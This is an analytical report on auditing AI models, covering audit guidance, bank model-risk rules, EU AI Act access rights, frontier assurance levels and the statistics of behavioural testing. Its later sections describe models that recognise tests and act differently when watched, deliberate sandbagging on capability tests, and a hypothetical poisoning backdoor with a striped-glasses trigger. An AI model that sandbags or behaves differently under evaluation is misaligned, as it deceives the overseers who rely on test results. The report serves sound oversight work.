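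The firm decides how accurate the tool must be based on the reasonable assurance it needs about revenue, how much of that assurance other procedures will provide, and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. The selection has to be good enough to provide the remaining assurance. Accounting specialists judge which indicators matter and how much weight to give each, and certification tests measure how well the model extracts and evaluates them.

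Auditors check whether the tool's overall result fits what they know about the company and watch for signs of a systematic problem while testing the selected contracts, but nobody reviews the classifications one by one. The FRC reasons that performance in testing is therefore a good proxy for performance in use. This holds only if the client's contracts resemble those used to test the tool. The firm in the example tries to ensure this by testing the tool on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology, and by setting criteria for when teams may use it.

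Overlooked contracts are harder to detect than false alarms. Suppose 50 of a client's 1,000 contracts are high-risk, and the tool selects 120, including 45 of the 50. By testing the 120, the auditors can find that 75 were false alarms, but they cannot find the 5 high-risk contracts among the other 880. The FRC names overestimating the tool's effectiveness as the main risk to the methodology, and the firm relies on certification and consultation with specialists to prevent it.

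The example does not call for a random sample of the unselected contracts, but one would provide more direct evidence. If the auditors read 60 of the 880, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 5 risky ones, so finding none would not show that the tool had missed very few. But if the tool had failed badly on this client's contracts and left 25 risky ones among the 880, the chance of finding at least one would be about 83 per cent.

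### When human review is a real check

The FRC's other example is a tool that summarises a company's board minutes. The auditor must still read the minutes, so the firm can accept more errors when it certifies the tool. The two examples differ in whether a person compares the output with the source.

A reviewer can find an error only by comparing the output with something else. If each statement in a summary cites a passage in the minutes, the auditor can quickly detect an invented or distorted statement. An omission has no citation to check, so if the summary leaves out a lawsuit, an auditor who checks its 12 citations will find 12 accurate statements and no sign of the lawsuit. Reading the minutes would reveal the omission but take up much of the time the tool could have saved.

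Reviewers must also be competent enough to recognise a mistake, and they must resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The FRC warns that its hypothetical summary tool tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong. The guidance mentions automation bias several times but offers little advice on preventing it beyond training. In the ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, calls this coverage tiny compared with the detail on process and compliance. He also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI tools in audit are features of existing products. His colleague Ian Pay notes that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the guidance assumes.

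The FRC suggests that an auditor who reviews an AI-generated list of risks might also identify risks independently. This works best if the auditor writes their own list before seeing the model's, which can reduce automation bias. A firm can also measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some, as with the misclassified invoices discussed earlier. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors, the firm should not assume that review catches nearly everything, although 10 are too few for a precise estimate.

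Escalation by the tool is a weaker safeguard than review of every output. The contract tool escalates to a person only when the model signals uncertainty, so this safeguard misses confident mistakes. The firm in the example tests whether the model escalates some deliberately ambiguous contracts, but this covers only the kinds of ambiguity the testers thought of. The FRC also suggests showing users the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), with references to the information it considered. An auditor can check the references, but the reasoning may leave out factors that influenced the answer, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* found.

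Reviewers cannot verify some outputs at the time of review. If a model estimates that a borrower has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting within three years, no document contains the right answer. A credit officer can reject an absurd figure or make a separate estimate, but cannot tell whether 4 per cent is more accurate than 6. The officer's signature makes somebody accountable for the decision but adds little evidence that the estimate is correct. That evidence has to come from the later repayment records of many borrowers.

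### Validating a bank's model

Guidance for American banks relies heavily on such records. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The guidance describes how banks might validate their own models. It does not govern outside auditors, but they can use a bank's validation work as evidence about a model such as the one that estimates loan losses.

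Conceptual soundness is one of the three components of validation. To assess it, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the testing done during development. The regulators acknowledge that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may not always be practical, and suggest interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models instead. They do not specify which interpretability measures to use. A bank that uses SHAP, for example, learns which inputs drive the model's estimates. A bank that benchmarks might find that a complex model gives a borrower a 3 per cent chance of default while a simple one gives 12 per cent, which is a reason to investigate. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence, because both may have been trained on data from the same years of economic growth.

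In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default probability of 2 per cent, the bank would expect about 200 defaults. If 310 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or conditions have changed, and the bank may have to adjust the model in either case. Even 200 defaults would not show that the model is accurate for every group, since estimates that are too high for one group can cancel out estimates that are too low for another. The bank also cannot directly check the estimates for applicants it rejected, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

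Ongoing monitoring tracks changes in products, clients and market conditions after the bank starts using the model. Defaults can take years to appear, so a shift in applicants' incomes may be an earlier sign that the model no longer fits.

The same principles apply to vendor models, even when the vendor withholds the code, data or methodology. The regulators still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance. They do not explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor withholds. In practice, the bank has to rely more on outcomes analysis and monitoring, which it can do with its own records.

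SR 26-2 is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a neural network that estimates default risk but not a language model that reads loan applications. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

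The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential executive order. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls could depend on the consequences of failure rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), points out that the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks. It also describes two forms of human control, in which a person either approves each action before it happens or monitors the system and can intervene in practice. Monitoring is much weaker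 if the system makes payments faster than anyone can stop them.

### Certifying the management system

A company can also offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence, but it covers the company's management system, not the model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. It can make the certificates more dependable but, as Compact notes, it does not cover assurance of individual AI systems either.

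Compact's article on the fictional SmartLoan-App argues that auditors can do useful work without waiting for a standard that covers individual systems. Its authors work at KPMG, which sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. A fictional case can illustrate a method but cannot show that the method finds real faults.

For each of three criteria, the article pairs a review of controls or documents with a technical test. For fairness, the auditors look for formal policies on bias and compare approval rates between groups. For reliability, they inspect the model's performance logs and run old applications through the system again. For security, they test access controls and examine about 5 to 10 data-handling operations to see whether the lender encrypts the data properly.

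Rerunning old applications can show that the system has not changed in ways that affect those cases, but repeatable results can still be wrong, as with the invoice model. The article therefore recommends that auditors also calculate some results by hand, using the same business rules and thresholds. They can do this for the last step, in which the system turns a risk score into an approval, a rejection or a referral to staff, but not for the score itself, which the system learned to calculate from past loans. To evaluate the score, they need repayment records or a separately built reference model, which the article includes among its other techniques.

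The article's advice on reporting is mostly sound. Auditors should disclose any limits on their access to training data or algorithms, and should describe how the system performed at the time of the audit without making promises about the future. But the article also tells them to separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as substantive tests, from those that support only limited assurance, such as reviews of controls and documents. Under assurance standards, the level of assurance applies to the engagement's conclusion and depends on the evidence as a whole. Tests of controls can contribute to reasonable assurance, as ISA 330 recognises. For example, thorough testing of release approvals could give reasonable assurance that the lender reviewed every release. Comparing approval rates among 50 applicants is a substantive test, but it could not give reasonable assurance that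 the model treats groups alike.

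## When do laws and audit frameworks call for access to a model's internals?

European Union law gives outsiders the right to inspect a model's internals, although for many systems only as a last resort. The guidance from the FRC and the American bank regulators gives no such right. The most detailed proposal for auditing the largest AI developers would go further than EU law by requiring access to internals in any audit that aims at high confidence. Six of those developers are now hiring auditors under an American accord, but its published timetable does not cover what the auditors may see.

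### Last-resort access under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as scoring loan applicants or recognising faces, and others because they are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements cover areas such as data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For some of these systems, the provider needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such systems.

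*Annex VII* in the European Commission's edition of the Act sets out what a notified body can examine. The body starts with the provider's technical documentation and, where relevant, also gets full access to the data the provider used to train and test the system. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

Point 4.5 then gives the notified body access to the trained model and the relevant parameters, which in a neural network include the weights. The notified body must need this access to assess whether the system meets the requirements, must have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and must give reasons for its request. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. The text leaves open whether the notified body may also change the model, for example by setting an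 activation to zero.

Suppose a provider trained a face-recognition system on 10 million images from a supplier, and somebody had planted 200 images among them that would train the system to identify anyone in striped glasses as one particular person. The Act requires protection against this kind of tampering where appropriate, and the documentation describes how the provider screens its images. A random sample of 10,000 images has about an 18 per cent chance of including a planted one. The system passes the notified body's own tests because nobody in the test photographs wears the glasses. The notified body could argue that no feasible set of tests covers every possible trigger, and ask for the weights. But the provider could reply that the system has passed every test, so nothing has proved insufficient.

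The notified body can give a better answer if it decided beforehand what evidence each requirement needs. Auditors working under ISAE 3000 routinely do this, because they choose their procedures to suit the claim. Annex VII, by contrast, puts the inspection of internals last for every requirement, including those that outside tests are poorly suited to check.

Few systems will go through this procedure, because providers of systems for most high-risk uses, including loan scoring and recruitment, assess their own compliance without a notified body. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of the system types that notified bodies can apply to assess. Besides regulated products, the list covers only remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

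A notified body will therefore not examine the bank's loan model, but a supervisor might. Article 74 of the European Union's Act gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for systems on the market, full access to the documentation and to the training and test data where they need it. For a bank, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. It can also obtain the system's source code on a reasoned request if it needs the code to assess conformity and if checks based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". Annex VII joins "exhausted" and "insufficient" with "and" instead of "or", so under Article 74 an authority that can show why further checks would not help may not have to carry them all out.

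The source code for the small loan network described earlier would show the form of its calculation but not its weights, the multipliers that training produced. The bank would normally keep those in a separate file. A supervisor with only the code could not tell whether missed payments raise or lower the score. To get the weights, the supervisor would have to argue that "source code" includes them, or rely on its general powers under EU product law, which Article 74 leaves in place.

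### What changed in 2026

The Omnibus changed when these access rules apply and to which systems, but not their wording. The requirements for high-risk uses such as loan scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority can demand source code under it only to assess conformity with those requirements, so the power will have little practical effect on loan models before the end of 2027.

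A loan model that a bank puts into service before that date stays outside the requirements until its design changes significantly. Banks retrain such models on newer loans, and a bank and its supervisor may disagree over whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The amendments also moved machinery into a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements and last-resort access do not apply directly. Medical devices and most other product groups were not moved. A notified body that assesses them can still use point 4.5, and must now also assess the provider's quality management system.

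The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, is now solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include regulated products and systems provided by banks. The Office can now demand source code under the conditions in Article 74, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and appoint outside auditors to help. It can also fine companies that do not comply.

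### General-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check its provider's compliance if requests for information have not settled the matter. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which come from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request access through an API (an interface for sending queries to a model) or through other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not require it to exhaust outside tests before it asks for internals.

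The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officially *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, sets out the details and has been in force since 10 August 2026. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. In the loan network, this access would let an evaluator read B and set it to zero. The access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include everything the provider's own employees have.

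The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could learn the test questions and train its next version on them. Independent experts may carry out the evaluation for the Commission, which checks, among other things, whether they had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. These rules give no right of access to a private auditor hired by the provider.

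The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to private auditing. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they meet the Act's obligations. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written-out reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, or by publishing the model's parameters. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt. Unless the developer publishes the parameters, this commitment guarantees evaluators access to outputs and reasoning, but not activations.

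| Provision | Who gets access | What they can reach | Main condition | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex VII, point 4.5 | Notified bodies | Trained model and relevant parameters | Other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient | Requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authorities | Source code | Other checks exhausted or insufficient | In application since August 2026, but for the same requirements |
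| Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | Weights, code and system state | Access appropriate to the evaluation | In application since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Outputs, reasoning and a version with few safeguards | Developer has signed the code | Voluntary |

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and his co-authors start with how much confidence an audit should give and work out what the auditor would need to see. They define four AI Assurance Levels, each adding to the access given at the level below. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit models and would benefit from demand for such work.

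| Level | Access to models | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, output probabilities, written reasoning | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
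| 2, moderate | Grey-box access; removal of all safeguards | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
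| 4, very high | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown even to well-funded experts | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Internal information first appears at level 1, as output probabilities. Suppose a language model refuses a dangerous request in all 100 of an auditor's attempts. The probabilities might show that it has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting its answer with "Certainly". Somebody who sent the request 1,000 times would then get about five such answers, but an auditor who relied on 100 attempts alone would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. An answer that starts with "Certainly" may still turn into a refusal, so the auditor would need to generate some of these answers and read them.

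A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get past the safeguards, and interview key staff. Otherwise, they mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. The proposal concedes that some standards in other fields would not count this work as an audit.

At level 2, the auditors work for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, which can reveal that it reported only the favourable ones. They also use access to internals to look for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. They compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the one customers use to confirm that they are the same. For example, the auditors could send the same 500 prompts to both and compare how often each gives a particular answer. This would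 expose a company that had substituted a more cautious model for the audit, as long as the two models answer differently enough.

Level 3 adds white-box access and comprehensive interpretability research, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and check the company's use of computing power for undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company has to pay them. Level 4 mainly adds checks on the company and its machines, such as unannounced inspections and tests for tampered chips. Brundage and his co-authors envisage level 4 for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

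Much of the added confidence at the upper levels therefore comes from watching the company more closely rather than from examining any one model more deeply. An auditor can fully understand a public chatbot and still miss a riskier internal model with access to more tools, a mistake the proposal calls portfolio blindness. Weak security around the weights can also matter more than anything auditors learn about the public model, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards.

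The levels suit claims about a whole company better than single claims. One sample conclusion for level 2 is that the company followed its approval procedure before a particular release. An auditor could establish this claim about process from records alone, perhaps even with reasonable assurance. If the model can recognise tests, a level 1 audit cannot rule out sandbagging, however many tests the auditors run. An audit report should therefore name the claim as well as the level.

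The forecast for level 2 depended on investment in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property. It was about whether such audits would be feasible, so a shortage of them would not refute it. Confirming it would require a completed audit that combined grey-box access, rerun evaluations, training logs, computing records and interviews across several departments. A review with only one or two of these would show that those parts are feasible, but not that the full combination is. The commitments that leading developers made in December 2026 do not show whether the forecast was right, because the developers promised only to hire an auditor.

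### The White House accord

Those commitments follow from an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though its signatories call it "morally binding", and federal legislation may follow. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

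The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By the end of that month, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

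This timetable does not specify whether the auditors will query models, see activations or only read documents. It also does not set the criteria, the level of assurance or who will receive the reports. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor who never queries or inspects a model. If that auditor confirmed only that the monitoring team and the board committee exist, the work could be competent and the conclusion true, but the audit would provide no evidence of how the models behave.

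Another difficulty is that the companies have to hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards for controls are due, so an auditor who starts early in January may have no final criteria to audit against. The auditor could use the time to learn how the company works, but should not help write the standards, because it would later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the deal has a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who can do this work. Her question is still a good one, because the December timetable requires an external auditor but sets no qualifications for one.

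Because the timetable does not specify what access auditors get, each auditor will have to negotiate it, preferably before signing the contract. An auditor checking a claim that a model does not deliberately fail tests of dangerous abilities, for example, has good reason to ask for the model's activations and for a version without safeguards. The contract should also let the auditor report any refusal of access to the people who will rely on the conclusion.

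### Secrecy and secure access

Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot undo the theft. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers might reveal one company's methods to another. Privacy law limits access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign members of an audit team from seeing certain information. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

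But each of these reasons justifies withholding only some of the material. An auditor can study a loan model's activations on invented applications without the customers' data or a copy of the weights. A company can withhold personal records on privacy grounds and still let the auditor examine the model. How much risk is worth accepting also depends on how much more auditors find when they have access to internals, and researchers have begun to measure this.

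The simplest safeguard is for auditors to work on the developer's premises, or on monitored devices that the developer supplies. Companies do something similar in mergers, when a small "clean team" examines secret files and takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. The developer can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything, and contracts can make auditors liable for leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would then need evidence that the summary leaves out nothing important.

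A secure computing environment can protect the weights more directly. The auditor's program runs alongside the model, and only its results leave the environment. In the loan network, the program could set B to zero for the rejected applicant and return the new score without showing the auditor any weights. The score can still reveal a weight, though. If the auditor knows that B was 2 and sees the score rise from −1 to 3, they can work out that the weight on B is −2. A few such results would reveal almost nothing about a model with billions of weights, but thousands of detailed results might reveal much more, so the environment has to limit what leaves it.

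Some environments also hide the auditor's tests from the developer. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried its PySyft system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trials used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that shield data from whoever operates the machine. By January 2026, the trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, so they do not show that the method works for a leading model.

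If the audit takes place on the developer's ordinary machines, those machines may log every test. But the developer also needs logs to detect anyone copying the weights. The Commission can order a provider to disable logging, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A private auditor could agree to let the developer log how much data leaves the environment but not the content of the tests.

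*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cites auditing standards including ISA 705 in support. But under ISA 705, auditors who cannot obtain enough evidence qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and they give an adverse opinion only when they have evidence of misstatements. By that logic, an auditor who asked for activations to check for sandbagging and was refused should report that the model's test results are unverified, but should not conclude that the model was sandbagging.

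## How much can behavioural testing show by itself?

An auditor who cannot access a model's activations can still send it inputs and judge its outputs. This behavioural testing works well for common failures, but the rarer a failure is, the more tests the auditor needs. No number of tests is enough if the model behaves differently whenever somebody tests it.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and an auditor tests n of those inputs, chosen at random. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes them all with probability

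(1 − p)^n

The auditor can look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen tests, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in 10 million uses |
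|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

These rates are upper limits, not estimates. A model that passes 3,000 tests may never fail in use, or it may fail 10,000 times in 10 million uses. If it fails one of the 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent. The chance that the true rate is below the limit also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before testing, so 95 per cent confidence does not mean a 95 per cent chance.

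*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful answers out of language models. A model that gives no harmful answers in the test could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57 per cent, and one that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520. But 299 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, so Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, rejects the view that such test sets are nearly worthless.

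The number of tests needed also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating audits as hypothesis tests. Suppose the criterion is a failure rate below 1 per cent. The developer needs about 300 tests without a failure to overturn a presumption that the model does not comply, but needs none if the auditor presumes that it does. In the second case, an auditor who runs only 30 tests has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no failure from a model that fails twice as often as allowed. Once someone has set the presumption and the acceptable risk of a wrong conclusion, the amount of evidence needed can be calculated.

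### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years.

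Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, a failure-free period gives only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. More generally, after a clean period of length s, the chance of getting through a further period of length t is

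s ÷ (s + t)

If we count uses instead of hours, a model that passed all of its 3,000 tests would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of completing 10 million uses without a failure.

An auditor who wants to claim more than testing alone can show needs good reasons to trust the system before testing it. A developer's track record is only a weak reason. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all four of a developer's earlier models met a very strict requirement, an observer with no other information should give the fifth a 5 in 6 chance of meeting it.

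Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The invoice model is closer to this case than to an autopilot, because it handles 200,000 invoices a year and servers could run 3 million test invoices in parallel.

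Judging the answers then takes most of the effort. At one minute each, 3 million answers would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years. A second model could judge them faster, but if it missed half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would double. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, a person would have to check about 3,000 false alarms.

If the auditor finds a failure and the developer retrains the model to fix it, the earlier clean test results are for a different model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can give high confidence that it did not.

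A developer might avoid all this testing by adding a filter, but only if the filter catches the model's actual failures at least as well as it catches the ones used to test it. In that case, if the model fails once in 1,000 uses and the filter misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested a similar assumption. Separate teams wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A model and a filter could likewise both fail on the same cleverly disguised request.

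Forecasting can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model answered it safely when tested. Suppose an auditor does this for 1,000 questions and finds that the most dangerous has a probability of 10^−4 and the tenth most dangerous has a probability of 10^−6. The tenth most dangerous is roughly the worst that a set of 100 questions would contain, so using ten times as many questions has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 questions will have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

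When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is accurate enough to warn a developer but too rough to confirm a precise limit. In their tests of worst-case forecasts, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method relies on the ten most dangerous test questions, so a different test set can change the forecast. Most of the experiments used the model's output probabilities, which an auditor with only black-box access does not have.

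*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers another way to estimate how often rare failures occur. Two thousand runs on each of two versions of a model typically produced no failures, so the researchers could not tell whether extra training had made failures rarer. Their method, which also needs more than black-box access, partly reverses the effect of that training on the model's raw output scores until failures are common enough to count, then uses that count to estimate the original rate.

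### Tests that do not resemble use

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent, but people often write many test prompts from a few templates. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates, 25 from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The prompts then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, by a standard approximation that Kaur uses. This raises the limit from 0.1 per cent to roughly 0.34 per cent.

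Asking a model the same question several times is useful, but it mainly shows how the model handles that question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict from 20 answers to the same prompt. The two differed for about 7.5 per cent of prompts.

An audit report should therefore state whether it counts harmful answers or the prompts that produced them. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes a test that used 328 prompts and sampled five answers to each. The report says that four prompts produced a harmful answer, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would have received one.

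The test inputs must also resemble those in real use. Suppose a fifth of a bank's loan applications arrive through a new mobile form, and none of the test cases do. If the model fails on every mobile application, running more of these tests will not reveal it. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This makes them a poor guide to ordinary use, although the comparison does not show whether they resemble real attacks.

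Finally, the 3/n limit covers only the version that the auditor tested, so the configuration drift discussed earlier can put it out of date.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is a safe assumption for the small loan network described earlier, which receives only two numbers and cannot detect a test from them. Language models receive much richer inputs, and many can distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

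*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

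These figures depend partly on the method. A fixed set of questions chosen for one model lowered the scores of others by up to 0.08, and the public transcripts may not match any company's real traffic. The study also measured what models can do when asked directly. Unprompted, a model might not consider whether it is being tested, or might not act on its suspicion.

Some models mention being evaluated without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of some scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. Anthropic reports significantly more of these remarks from the later Sonnet 5 than from its earlier models.

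Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss awareness that it doesn't voice. Anthropic states that its Mythos 5 model does not always mention its suspicions that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of that model's activations found signs of unspoken suspicion in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

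A model's awareness of being tested matters to an auditor if it changes the model's behaviour. A model may behave better because it detects a test, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. Experiments that alter models' activations, which a later section describes, show that this awareness can affect behaviour relevant to safety.

Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, it will fail about 3 of 3,000 tests. The auditor will notice a problem but underestimate the failure rate tenfold. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, it has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. If it does, the auditor would expect at most 10,000 failures in 10 million uses, when the true number is about 100,000. None of the 12 models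 in *EvalDetectBench* separated tests from real use that reliably, but its transcripts included some tests that were much harder to recognise than others.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. An auditor can also make tests harder to recognise by using real cases, such as past loan applications, and sending them through the same channel as live ones. If neither is possible, the auditor may have to decline to give a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give one on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

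### Deliberate failure

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It can especially undermine claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, because the evidence for such a claim is that the model failed the test. A developer could train a model to fail, or a model might sandbag on its own if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

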